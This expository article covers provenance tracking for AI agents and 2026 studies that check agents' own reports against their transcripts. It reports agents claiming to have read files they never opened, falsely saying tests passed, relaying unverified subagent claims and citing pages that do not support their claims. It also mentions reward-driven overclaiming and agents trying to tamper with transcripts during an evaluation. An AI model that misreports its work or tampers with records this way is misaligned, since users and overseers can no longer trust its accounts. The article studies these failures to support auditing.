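# Agents' Own Reports of Data Origin and Independent Tracking of the Data They Access

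## Provenance records: what is observed and what the agent declares

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools such as file readers, web search or a command line. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request for a tool, ordinary software around the model, called the runtime (or the harness in many papers), carries out the request and returns the result as more text for the model to read. Because every request and result passes through the runtime, it can keep a transcript, which is a chronological record of each message, tool call and tool result in a run.

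Someone who receives a report from such an agent may need to know which data went into it. A lawyer may want to find out whether a confidential contract was used for a paragraph, or an engineer may be looking for the web page that led to a wrong figure. They can check the agent's own statement of its sources, in citations or in a note on what it consulted. They can also check the record that the runtime, or the operating system beneath it, made while the agent was working. The model does not write this record, and it can conflict with the agent's statement.

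### What a provenance record contains

Provenance is the history of how a thing came to be. The standard vocabulary for it in computing comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. The consortium's *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines provenance as a record of who and what took part in making, influencing or delivering a piece of data. Its model has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a web page. An activity, such as running a query, happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An agent is whatever bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, which includes people and organisations as well as running software. From here on, "agent" has a narrower meaning, the language model with its tools.

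Relations connect the types. An activity *used* an entity, an activity *generated* an entity, and one entity was *derived from* another. If an agent opens a price list and then writes a summary, the writing step used the price list and generated the summary, and the summary may derive from the price list. Software can log the first two relations as events, but the third is a claim that the content of the price list affected the content of the summary. Moreau and Missier distinguish derivation from a chain of usage and generation, which is necessary for derivation but not sufficient. For example, a painter may mix a colour and never apply it to the canvas. The painting session used that paint and generated the picture, but few people would say that the picture derives from that paint. PROV-DM leaves open how to establish what else derivation requires.

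A complete usage log is thus better at ruling sources out than at confirming them. If no step used a file, directly or through something made from it, the output cannot derive from that file. But the output does not necessarily derive from every file that a step used.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, applies this vocabulary to agent runs. A transcript often keeps a tool call, its arguments and its result in one entry. The survey splits that entry into an activity (the call) and an entity (the output), joined by a "generated" link. It also adds to every link a note of how that link came to exist, which the W3C's core relations do not contain.

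### Observed, inferred and declared links

An observed link is one that software outside the model recorded as the access happened. Wang and colleagues call it "instrumented". When the runtime passes a file to the model, it can record that the step used that file, without any interpretation. An inferred link is worked out afterwards by a person, by a model or by comparing states. A declared link, such as a citation, rests only on the agent's word.

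Wang and colleagues rank declared links as the weakest, mainly because a citation may not support the sentence the agent attached it to. An agent can also name a file it never opened, which is why the benchmark OverclaimBench compares agents' reports with their transcripts. Links taken from the model's written-out reasoning also count as declared, because that reasoning is text the model produced, not an observation of the computation behind its answer. Wang and colleagues base the ranking on how the links arise and do not measure an error rate for each class. They still accept the use of links taken from stated reasons if people report them as declared rather than recorded, and validate them by replaying the run or having annotators judge them, because pointing to the log is not enough.

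Some relations belong to only one class. "Used" and "generated" are always observed in this scheme. For most steps, an investigator has to infer whether a source changed what the step did, for example by replaying the run without the source. An exception is a step that the runtime itself starts in response to an event, such as a retry after an error, because the log already contains the cause. No log, however detailed, records whether a passage supports a claim, so someone has to read both and judge.

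Wang and colleagues would therefore have a company that wants auditable agents keep its logs at the level of steps and spend its money on the means to replay runs and on a fixed procedure for judging claims. Paying for finer logs, down to single tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), would yield more "used" links but still no links of influence or support.

The note of origin also makes it possible to describe a bad citation at all. Take a source *d* and a claim *c*. If the agent declares that *d* supports *c* and no independent judge has found that it does, Wang and colleagues speak of a citation error. If a judge finds support and the agent cited nothing, they speak of an attribution gap. A record that stored both kinds of link simply as "supports" would lose the difference. (Whether anyone could alter the record later is a separate matter, on which the systems in the survey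 report almost nothing.)

In 2006, *Issues in Automatic Provenance Collection*, by Braun, Garfinkel and colleagues, separated "observed" from "disclosed" provenance. They had built a version of Linux, the Provenance-Aware Storage System (PASS), that monitored every process. When a program started, PASS recorded the executable, the libraries and the command line. It then recorded each input the program read, and when the program wrote a file, PASS attached the accumulated history to it. This is observed provenance, which the system collects without help from the user. In a disclosed system, users or applications supply the history and the system only stores it.

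Braun and colleagues found faults in both observed and disclosed provenance. An observing system that cannot interpret events has to record everything that might belong to a file's history, which produces what they call false provenance. It also misses any event outside the part of the computer it monitors. Disclosed provenance carries more meaning, but it exists only where people work with tools that supply it. For example, GenePattern, a program for biological analysis, could record exactly which analysis turned an input into a result. It could not reliably identify which version of the mathematics library the computer had used, or detect that a researcher had "fixed" an input file outside the program. PASS could supply both facts, so the two records together could explain why the same analysis gave different results from one week to the next.

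*Layering in Provenance Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Braun and colleagues, 2009) describes a second version of PASS, in which the same Harvard group combined observed and disclosed provenance. When an application wrote a file through the system's disclosure interface, it sent its own account of the file's history along with the data. The operating system stored that account alongside its own record that the program had written the file, which it always kept.

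Neither Harvard paper puts disclosed provenance at the bottom of a ranking, probably because the disclosures came from program code, such as a workflow engine reporting operations it had just carried out. A language model's list of sources is generated text, and nothing in how it is generated ties it to what the model actually read. The old and new terms also draw the line in different places. The operating system treats an agent's runtime as one more application, so a transcript from the runtime would count as disclosed in the Harvard sense. A reader who doubts the model would call the same transcript observed, because the model did not write it. Braun and colleagues conceded that the line "is not always crisp". For agents, the important distinction is whether the record comes from outside the model.

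### Access, influence and support

A source can be related to an agent's output in three ways: access, influence and support. Access means the agent read the source. Influence means the output would have been different without the source. Support means the source's content backs what the output states. Each can occur without the others, but people often treat evidence of one as evidence of another.

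- **Access alone.** A search returns ten passages and the runtime puts all ten in front of the model. One of them concerns a different company. A replay without that passage gives the same answer, and the passage backs nothing in it.
- **Influence alone.** An update to a mathematics library changes the rounding of a figure in a report. The agent never read the library's code, and the library is no evidence for the figure.
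- **Support alone.** An agent writes from memory of its training data that a firm's quarterly revenue exceeded $2 billion. A filing that it never opened gives the figure as $2.1 billion. The filing supports the sentence and had no part in the run.

Access, influence and support require different tests. Access can be checked directly in a log. Testing influence requires comparing the actual run with one in which the source is removed or changed. To test support, a third party reads the source and the claim and needs to know nothing about the run, though Wang and colleagues add that the judges must decide in advance how strong the backing has to be. Access and influence can hold without support. For example, an agent may read a false note in its memory and act on it, even though the note gives no good ground for the action.

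Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues encountered a case in a real laboratory where the files a program read differed from the files that influenced its output. Researchers had run about 400 experiments on 60 specimens to study how cracks heat up under vibration, and had stored the logs in XML files. A Python script read all of the files to find the ones it needed, then drew its plots from those. PASS reported that each plot derived from every file. A tracker inside Python recorded which documents the script had actually used, but not where they had come from. Both records were needed to identify the right files and their origins.

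### Taint tracking and labels

Provenance records are mostly consulted after a run, while taint tracking uses information about origin during the run to decide where data may go. The software attaches a label, such as "confidential", to data at a source, which is any point where data enters the system. It then passes the label on to whatever it computes from that data, a step known as propagation. When the data reaches a sink, which is an action such as sending an email or writing to a database, the software checks the label and may block the action.

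Most outputs draw on several inputs, so labels have to combine. In 1976 Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, worked out how. Each object has a security class. Write L(*a*) for the class of object *a*, A → B for "information in class A may flow into class B", and A ⊕ B for the class of anything computed from data of classes A and B. When a program computes a value from *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and stores it in *b*, security requires

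L(*a*₁) ⊕ … ⊕ L(*a*ₙ) → L(*b*).

If *b* has a fixed class, as an external mailbox would, the system must block any flow that breaks this condition. If the class of *b* varies with its contents, as with a draft, the system raises that class until the condition holds.

Denning then shows that A ⊕ B must be the least upper bound, or join, of A and B, which is the lowest class into which both may flow. If it were not an upper bound, a system could permit *c* := *a* + *b* while forbidding *c* := *a*, and anyone could bypass the ban by running the first statement with *b* = 0. It must be the least upper bound because, if A and B may each flow into class C, a program can move both values there separately and then combine them, so forbidding the combination would achieve nothing. A finite set of classes with such joins and a lowest class forms a lattice.

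The simplest lattice is a line of classes, such as unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret, where the join of two classes is the higher one. Classes can also be sets. In a system with medical, financial and criminal records, data computed from a medical and a financial record belongs to the class {medical, financial} and may go only to places with both clearances. In both kinds of lattice, combined data keeps every restriction on its inputs.

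Denning's concern was secrecy. An agent that reads web pages also faces hostile text that may steer it, so its data needs a second label for integrity, meaning how far the data can be trusted. Wang and colleagues describe Fides, a defence for agents that enforces both labels. The labels combine separately, so a result is as secret as its most secret input and only as trustworthy as its least trusted one. Combining data can only make a label stricter, which for integrity means closer to "untrusted". Relaxing a label requires declassification, a deliberate and authorised decision.

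How much a tracker labels depends on what it counts as a flow. Denning counts any case in which one value affects another, including flows that no instruction carries out. After the statement "if *a* = 0 then *b* := 0", if *b* started at a nonzero value, anyone who looks at *b* learns whether *a* was zero, even when the assignment never ran. She calls this an implicit flow. By that standard, the rejected XML files in the laboratory did affect the plots, since the script examined each one and different contents could have changed the selection. PASS's answer was therefore not exactly wrong under this strict definition, though it was useless to the researchers. A tracker with a broad definition of flow tends to over-taint, meaning it labels outputs with sources that made no difference to them, while one with a narrow definition misses some sources that did.

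Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues point out that a label also carries less information than a provenance record. The label "confidential", for example, does not identify the contract that imposed the restriction. Denning's set-based classes can partly remedy this. If each label is a set of source names, the join is the union of the sets, and an output arrives at the sink with a list of every source that may have reached it, but no record of the steps in between.

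### The supplier report

Suppose a company asks an agent for a report on one of its suppliers. The company uses three confidentiality levels (public, internal and confidential, in rising order) and two integrity levels (trusted and untrusted). The transcript shows that the agent reads a price list P, a contract C and a web page W, then writes the report. At the end of the report, the agent lists P and an audit file A as its sources, but the transcript has no entry for opening A.

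| Source | Confidentiality | Integrity | Read, according to the transcript | Declared by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price list P | internal | trusted | yes | yes |
| Contract C | confidential | trusted | yes | no |
| Web page W | public | untrusted | yes | no |
| Audit file A | internal | trusted | no | yes |

The observed set is therefore {P, C, W} and the declared set is {P, A}. Both concern access. We do not yet know which of the four sources influenced the report's wording or which support its claims.

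## How agents' reports of what they read compare with their transcripts

Several studies from 2026 compare agents' final reports with their transcripts and count errors like those in the supplier report, which lists a file the agent never opened and omits two sources the agent read. Most of these studies are about coding agents, which edit files and run commands in a software project, because these agents leave detailed logs and some developers publish the logs.

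### Files reported as read but never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, which measures how often agents present a review as complete when they have skipped part of the material. In each of its five tasks, an agent is given a folder of files and asked for a one-page brief that also explains how the agent scoped its review. The folders hold a billing service's code (100 files), an infrastructure configuration (100), the code for a payments service awaiting release (221), a collection of mathematical proofs (240) and a software team's backlog (519).

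The agent can finish because all the files are available and each folder fits into the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model tested. The largest folder fills 76% of the smallest window.

Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line tools. Four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ran in Anthropic's tool, Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks. This left 1,140 runs.

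For every run, a program used the transcript to determine which files the agent had "touched". A file counts as touched if a tool result the model could see contained at least one line found in no other file in the folder. A file name alone does not count. Reads by subagents, which are agents the main agent starts to do part of the work, do count.

A run counts as complete if the agent touched every file. For each incomplete run, a language model (Claude Opus 4.8) received the agent's final message, its saved report, and a list of touched and untouched files. The model classified the agent as having admitted that it left files untouched, not disclosed this, or explicitly claimed to have read everything.

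In 774 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. It claimed a full review in 409 of these incomplete runs (52.8%), did not disclose the gap in 213 (27.5%) and admitted it in 152 (19.6%). Smyth and colleagues call the first two outcomes, which make up 80.4% of incomplete runs, misleading. The last three columns of the table show shares of each model's incomplete runs.

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Explicit false claim | Gap undisclosed | Misleading in total |
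|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 of 100 | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 of 100 | 59.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 of 100 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
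| GLM-5.3 | 40 of 100 | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 of 100 | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 of 100 | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 of 100 | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |

Models with similar totals can behave quite differently. Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim but usually did not mention what it had skipped, while Claude Fable 5, with almost the same total, nearly always made the false claim outright.

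Some of the false claims are extreme. In one run of the proof task, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one file and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Other claims are harder to classify. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. That was true, and in provenance terms the compile step used all 221 files. But only 136 of them entered the model's context, because compiling a file does not show the model what the file contains. The judge classed this run as an undisclosed gap.

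In another run of the proof task, Claude Opus 5 reported reading 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, which matches its transcript, and said the main gap was 113 unread proofs in one subfolder.

Smyth and colleagues also planted between one and four defects in each folder, such as a fraud alarm whose response someone had switched off. Runs with an explicit false claim missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. The false claim probably didn't cause the misses, since agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), though many of those admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to spot. The most important factor was whether the agent had read the relevant lines. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines that established it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. A false claim is still harmful because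 it leaves the recipient with no reason to look again.

### What the criterion and the judge do to the figures

The touch criterion is lenient because it counts a file as touched even if the agent read only one line. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. In one complete run, GPT-5.6-sol saw 57% of the lines in the proof folder but wrote that it had read all 240 proofs, and the benchmark does not count this against it. A stricter criterion would raise the 67.9%. The number of misleading runs could rise but not fall, because every run now counted as misleading would remain so. The 80.4% could move either way, depending on how candid the reports were in the newly incomplete runs.

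The criterion is strict in that the agent has to see a whole line that no other file contains. In the Claude Opus 5 run where the agent admitted its gap, the agent also reported checking the headers of all 240 proofs, but it counts as touching only 87 files, probably because many header lines recur across proofs or because it printed only parts of them. An agent that used a script to extract one field from every file would likewise not count as touching those files. This strictness may inflate the 67.9% somewhat. It should matter less for the explicit false claims, because the judge was instructed to count only claims of having read files in full.

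The judge is a greater source of uncertainty. Smyth and colleagues had it classify all 774 incomplete runs eight times, and it gave the same answer every time for 91.1% of them. Most of the inconsistency was between an explicit claim and an undisclosed gap, so the total of 80.4% is more stable than the split between the two. But this test measures only consistency, so a judge that was always too harsh would pass it, and Smyth and colleagues report no comparison with human labels. They print seventeen runs with the agents' own words, and the verdicts on these are easy to accept, but they picked runs whose wording made the verdict evident. For three combinations of task and verdict, they found no run clear enough to print.

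In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) had a model judge whether an agent's log backed the claims in its final report. On a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 67% and a human coder accepted 36%. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.185 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. The OverclaimBench judge has an easier task because it receives the list of untouched files and doesn't have to search a log. If it were also lenient towards agents, the 80.4% would be too low, but nobody has checked which way it errs.

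The choice of tasks probably limits the figures more than the criterion or the judge does. Smyth and colleagues designed the folders largely by testing them on Claude Opus, and made them large and deeply nested partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The 67.9% figure therefore applies to long, tedious reviews and does not estimate how an agent would behave if it had only five files to read.

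### Work that reports leave out

OverclaimBench tests whether agents claim to have read things they did not. Agents far more often make the opposite error of omitting work they did, though much of this is because any summary leaves things out.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. For each session, they compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls and its final report. To make the prose comparable with the tool calls, they reduced each record to a sequence of actions, each assigned one of six types: reading, writing, executing commands, using the network, orchestrating (task lists and subagents) and other. They classified the tool calls with fixed rules. For the prose, they first used a model to extract individual statements.

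Their omission rate is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. It averaged 90.6% over 5,115 sessions. This figure mostly measures how short the reports are, because the method matches each claim to at most one action. A sentence such as "I checked all the configuration files" counts as only one read. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so the rate for such a session cannot fall below 93%, even if every claim is true and well chosen. The figure still shows that a file's absence from a report is hardly any evidence that the agent did not read it.

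The second measure, recoverability, is how well a model that sees only the report can list the types of action in the session. The score, which drops for both wrong and missing actions, averaged 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Naming the type of an action is easier than naming the file involved, so a reader who tried to reconstruct an agent's sources from such a report would probably do worse. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code, so the short reports were not a sign of trouble.

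Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports drift towards the plan when the agent has departed from it. Write LCS for the length of the longest series of action types that two sequences share in the same order. They define

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / length of plan

repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] / length of report.

Suppose an agent plans to read, write and execute, but instead reads twice and writes. It then reports that it read a file, edited another and ran the tests. The log contains two of the three planned steps, so divergence is 1/3. The report matches the plan in three steps and the log in two, so repair is also 1/3. Positive repair means the report is closer to the plan than to what happened.

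Across 2,327 sessions, repair had a median of zero and was positive in 38.7% of them. It tended to be higher in sessions with more divergence (rank correlation 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich interpret this to mean that agents describe departures from the plan as if they had been part of it.

Some of that correlation follows from how divergence and repair are defined. If divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order. The report then shares with the log anything it shares with the plan, so repair cannot be positive. As more planned steps go missing from the log, the maximum possible repair rises. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, but that does not remove this link, so the correlation is weaker evidence that reports drift toward the plan than it looks. Such drift may well exist, and it would be one explanation of how the audit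 file got into the supplier report: the agent planned to read the file and later listed it.

The individual cases are more persuasive. One agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only run text searches through the test files. Another reported that it had created a pull request (a formal proposal to merge code), although it had run no command that could create one.

### False claims in everyday coding sessions

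In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 ordinary reports from SWE-chat, checked them by hand against the sessions' records, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). This figure covers any statement about the work, including whether a repair succeeded, so it is not the rate at which reports list the wrong sources.

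Errors about sources appear rare in the data from Yang and colleagues, who sorted 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success. Only three claims (0.9%) attributed information to the wrong source. In one of these, the agent said that HTML provided by the user was the output of one component, but it matched another. Another 13 claims misstated whether, when or how the agent had acted. Source errors may be rare partly because the sample includes only claims that users challenged, and a developer notices a broken build within minutes but may never find out that a paragraph came from a different file.

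Another twelve claims attributed real results to the wrong version of something. In one session, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on was for the previous version. This kind of error is hard to spot in a provenance record because the agent names a real check on the right service, and a reader can tell only from the version number that the check doesn't support the claim.

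*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a broader but less detailed study. With the help of a language model, Tang and colleagues extracted 16,118 episodes of misalignment, defined as breakdowns that the developer visibly objected to, from 20,574 coding sessions. The agent had misreported the status of its own work in 22.58% of the episodes (not sessions). This figure excludes false reports that developers believed or quietly worked around. Episodes became less frequent over time, but the share with inaccurate self-reports rose. The rise was no longer statistically significant in either code editors or command-line tools when Tang and colleagues analyzed them separately.

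The data in these three studies overlap. The study by Yang and colleagues and the one by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used only SWE-chat, which also supplied over a quarter of the sessions in the study by Tang and colleagues. SWE-chat's sessions come from developers who chose to publish their logs, and most of them used Claude Code.

Model developers also report the problem in their system cards, the documents in which companies describe their testing of the models they release. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding traffic.

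### When agents report to one another

Information about origin can also disappear between agents. Suppose the main agent in the supplier example had asked a subagent to look into the contract, and the subagent read C and sent back a paragraph. The main agent's transcript would contain the paragraph but no entry for opening C, and if the subagent did not mention the contract, the main agent could not list it. Conversely, the audit file A, which the main agent listed without opening, might appear in the transcript of a subagent that did open it. Command-line tools store subagents' sessions in different ways, so Smyth and colleagues had to collect those records before they could measure what a run had read.

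They also tested how delegation affects reports. Six Claude and GPT models repeated the five tasks, in 600 runs with subagents forbidden and 600 with subagents required. When subagents were required, the agents on average touched 97.3% of the files instead of 86.9% and reported 69.6% of the planted defects instead of 49.9%. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

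Delegation reduced the number of misleading reports from 276 to 183, so it is still the better choice for someone who wants fewer of them. But when a gap remained, the agents were less likely to disclose it. Most of this drop in disclosure came from the Claude models, because the GPT models disclosed hardly any gaps with or without delegation. One possible reason for the drop is that the main agent sees only what its subagents send back and does not know what they skipped. The experiment does not test this explanation, but it would fit with Anthropic's acknowledgment in the Claude Opus 5 system card, quoted by Smyth and colleagues, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

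Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, examined how well another model can trace an error from such second-hand reports. In a simulated supply chain, six agents in turn handle certification of raw material, manufacture, inspection, freight and two stages of intake. Each agent sees only what its own company's tools show it. Software plants a defect at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicts earlier figures or a missing record. Each agent files a report saying whether it noticed anything wrong, what kind of problem it was, which step it suspects and on what evidence.

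An auditor, a different model from those in the chain, must then name the step where the defect entered. It reads the filed reports and the initial documentation in one condition, and the raw documentation of the same cases in the other. The defect enters at each of the five steps equally often, so an auditor that always named the same step would be right 20% of the time.

With GPT-4.1 Mini agents in the chain, the auditor found the right step in 26.0% of cases from the agents' reports and 63.9% from the raw documentation. With Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, the figures were 63.2% and 63.3%. The auditor was the same model throughout, so the difference comes from what the agents wrote. When a record was missing, GPT-4.1 Mini named the first step in 95% of its attributions, wherever the defect had entered. The steps Claude Haiku named varied with the true position and were often right. With either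 chain, the auditor picked a step that some agent had proposed in 95% of cases, so it was about as accurate as the agents' suggestions.

To isolate the effect of those suggestions, Arslan deleted only the clause "Suspected origin" and the step number that followed it from the reports. The table shows the auditor's accuracy, split by whether any agent in the chain had suggested the true step.

| Agents in the chain | True step among their suggestions | Full reports | Reports without the clause | Raw documentation |
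|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | no | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | yes | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no | 8.7% | 35.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | yes | 80.6% | 71.6% | 69.1% |

Deleting the clause with the suggested step helped a great deal when the suggestions were wrong and hurt when they were right. The averages for Claude Haiku were nearly identical because two effects cancelled out. The auditor did better with reports than with documentation when an agent had suggested the right step, and far worse when none had. The similar averages therefore don't show that the reports preserved everything in the documentation. Even without the clause, the reports fell short of the raw documentation in three of the four rows, so the suggested step is only part of the problem.

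In provenance terms, the suspected step is a declared link, and the auditor mostly repeated it without checking. A further test supports this. Under a neutral prompt, the auditor accused nobody in 7,996 defect-free cases where the agents had raised no alarm. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent company in 34.4% of cases with GPT-4.1 Mini and 62.6% with Claude Haiku.

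The headline figure of 26.0% warrants caution. It comes from a prompt that told the auditor a defect existed; with the neutral prompt, accuracy for the GPT-4.1 Mini chain was 38.2%. The deletion experiment was also exploratory. Arslan had preregistered a different hypothesis, about shared responsibility in longer chains, and found no support for it. But the main effect recurred with two stronger auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in a simulated software-delivery chain. In all six of these comparisons, removing a wrong suggestion raised accuracy, by 8.5 to 61.1 percentage points. Removing a correct one lowered accuracy less consistently, and did not clearly lower it in the software chain. Both settings are artificial, and nobody has repeated the test on a working system.

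### Why false reports need no intent to deceive

These studies all compare a statement with a record, which can show that the statement is false or unsupported but not why the agent produced it. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause from the conversation for 48.17% of the inaccurate self-reports they found. Smyth and colleagues defined overclaiming so that identifying it requires no judgement about intent, and they discuss several ways it could arise without intent.

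One explanation is the way developers train agents. Training often gives a whole attempt a single score. If the grader sees only the final message, a confident claim of completion gets the same score whether or not the agent did the work, and an honest note about unread files may lower the score. Training then reinforces whatever produced the high score. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that its earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models that admitted failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change and were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs, so the benefit of that training evidently did not carry over to tedious but feasible work.

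False reports could arise even if the graders had been perfect. Suppose the training tasks were short enough that the agent always did what it reported. Nothing in training would then have taught the model to treat doing the work and reporting it done differently. The difference would appear only later, on a task with 500 files.

A third possibility is that a model reading something familiar reports what it expected to find. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form and reported having checked the argument line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest, only as an interpretation, that the model may have reconstructed the proof it expected instead of following the one in the file. Relayed claims are easier to explain, since an agent that repeats a subagent's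 mistake may have seen no evidence against it.

None of this rules out deception in other cases. Smyth and colleagues cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. According to METR, an evaluation organisation that investigated the incident, agents that expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts tried ways of tampering with them.

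## Why citations and stated reasons do not establish origin

A language model produces a citation the same way it produces the sentence before it, by predicting which link or reference number fits there. It can often pick the right one, because the passage it used is usually still in its context, but it may cite a different passage. In the supplier report, the agent could take a price from the contract C and cite the price list P, which supports the sentence because it gives the same price but is not where the agent got it.

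Some products, such as Anthropic's Citations API, restrict a model's citations to exact positions in the documents supplied to it. These citations let a reader find the passage, but they do not show that the passage influenced what the model wrote.

Stated reasons do not establish origin either, because some of the computation behind an answer never appears in the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested whether models do better when the prompt includes filler tokens, which carry no information about the problem. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on one task rose from 51.0% to 61.7%. Since the filler contained no reasoning, the model must have used the extra tokens for computation that was not visible in the text. The effect varied a lot, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with filler on multiplication.

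### Working links to pages that do not back the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured how well citations hold up in reports by research agents. They gave 14 models a web search tool and research questions from a pool of 130. A parser then extracted each citation from the finished reports together with the sentences it covered, and a program fetched the cited page. Each citation received three pass-or-fail scores:

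- **Link.** The page loads.
- **Relevance.** A language model judges that the page, cut to 5,000 characters, is on the same topic as the claim.
- **Facts.** A language model judges that the page supports the facts, numbers and dates in the claim. A claim fails if the page contradicts it or does not mention it, or if the judge is uncertain.

| Model | Link | Relevance | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
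| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open-weight) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A reader who clicks a few links and sees pages on the right topic learns little about whether the claims are sound. GPT-5.4 had the best links of these models, but more than half of its citations failed the fact check.

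Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls for two of the models. More searching made the citations less accurate:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts | Claude Opus 4.6, facts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The average drop of "approximately 42%" that Onweller and colleagues report is in percentage points, and is the mean of a 62-point drop for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point drop for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model combining more passages mixes up which fact came from which page. That is plausible, but a deeper search may also produce longer reports with more specific claims, which are easier to get wrong. The parser may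 also contribute, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so an agent that meant to cite only the last sentence fails on the others. Onweller and colleagues adjusted the fact judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they give no error rate for it.

None of the three scores establishes where the agent got its information. A cited page can fail the fact check even though the agent used it, because the agent misreported what it read. It can also pass when the agent wrote the sentence from memory and added the citation afterwards.

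### Where citation errors enter a research pipeline

Many research systems divide the work between several agents. Searchers summarise or excerpt web pages, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, developed a way to find the agent that introduced a citation error. They test what each agent wrote only against what that agent received, and assume that its inputs were correct. For each sentence that needs a citation, a language model works through these steps:

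1. It collects every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If the passages do not fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. It discards passages that had no citation of their own. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. It looks at the citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the agent dropped them. If they cover only some of the passages needed, they are insufficient.

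To trace an error in the final report, Hirsch and colleagues first test the agent that wrote the report. If that agent handled the sentence correctly, they test whichever agent wrote the supporting passages, and continue back until they find an error or reach a source document. They rely on the run's log to list the web addresses the system retrieved, and they remove any citation to an address not on the list. They also take the page text from the log, because pages may have changed or disappeared since the run.

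They applied the method to three open-source systems on 20 research questions. In the table, "supported" means the share of sentences backed by their citations, out of all sentences that need a citation.

| System | Supported | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Hallucinations among all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
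| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

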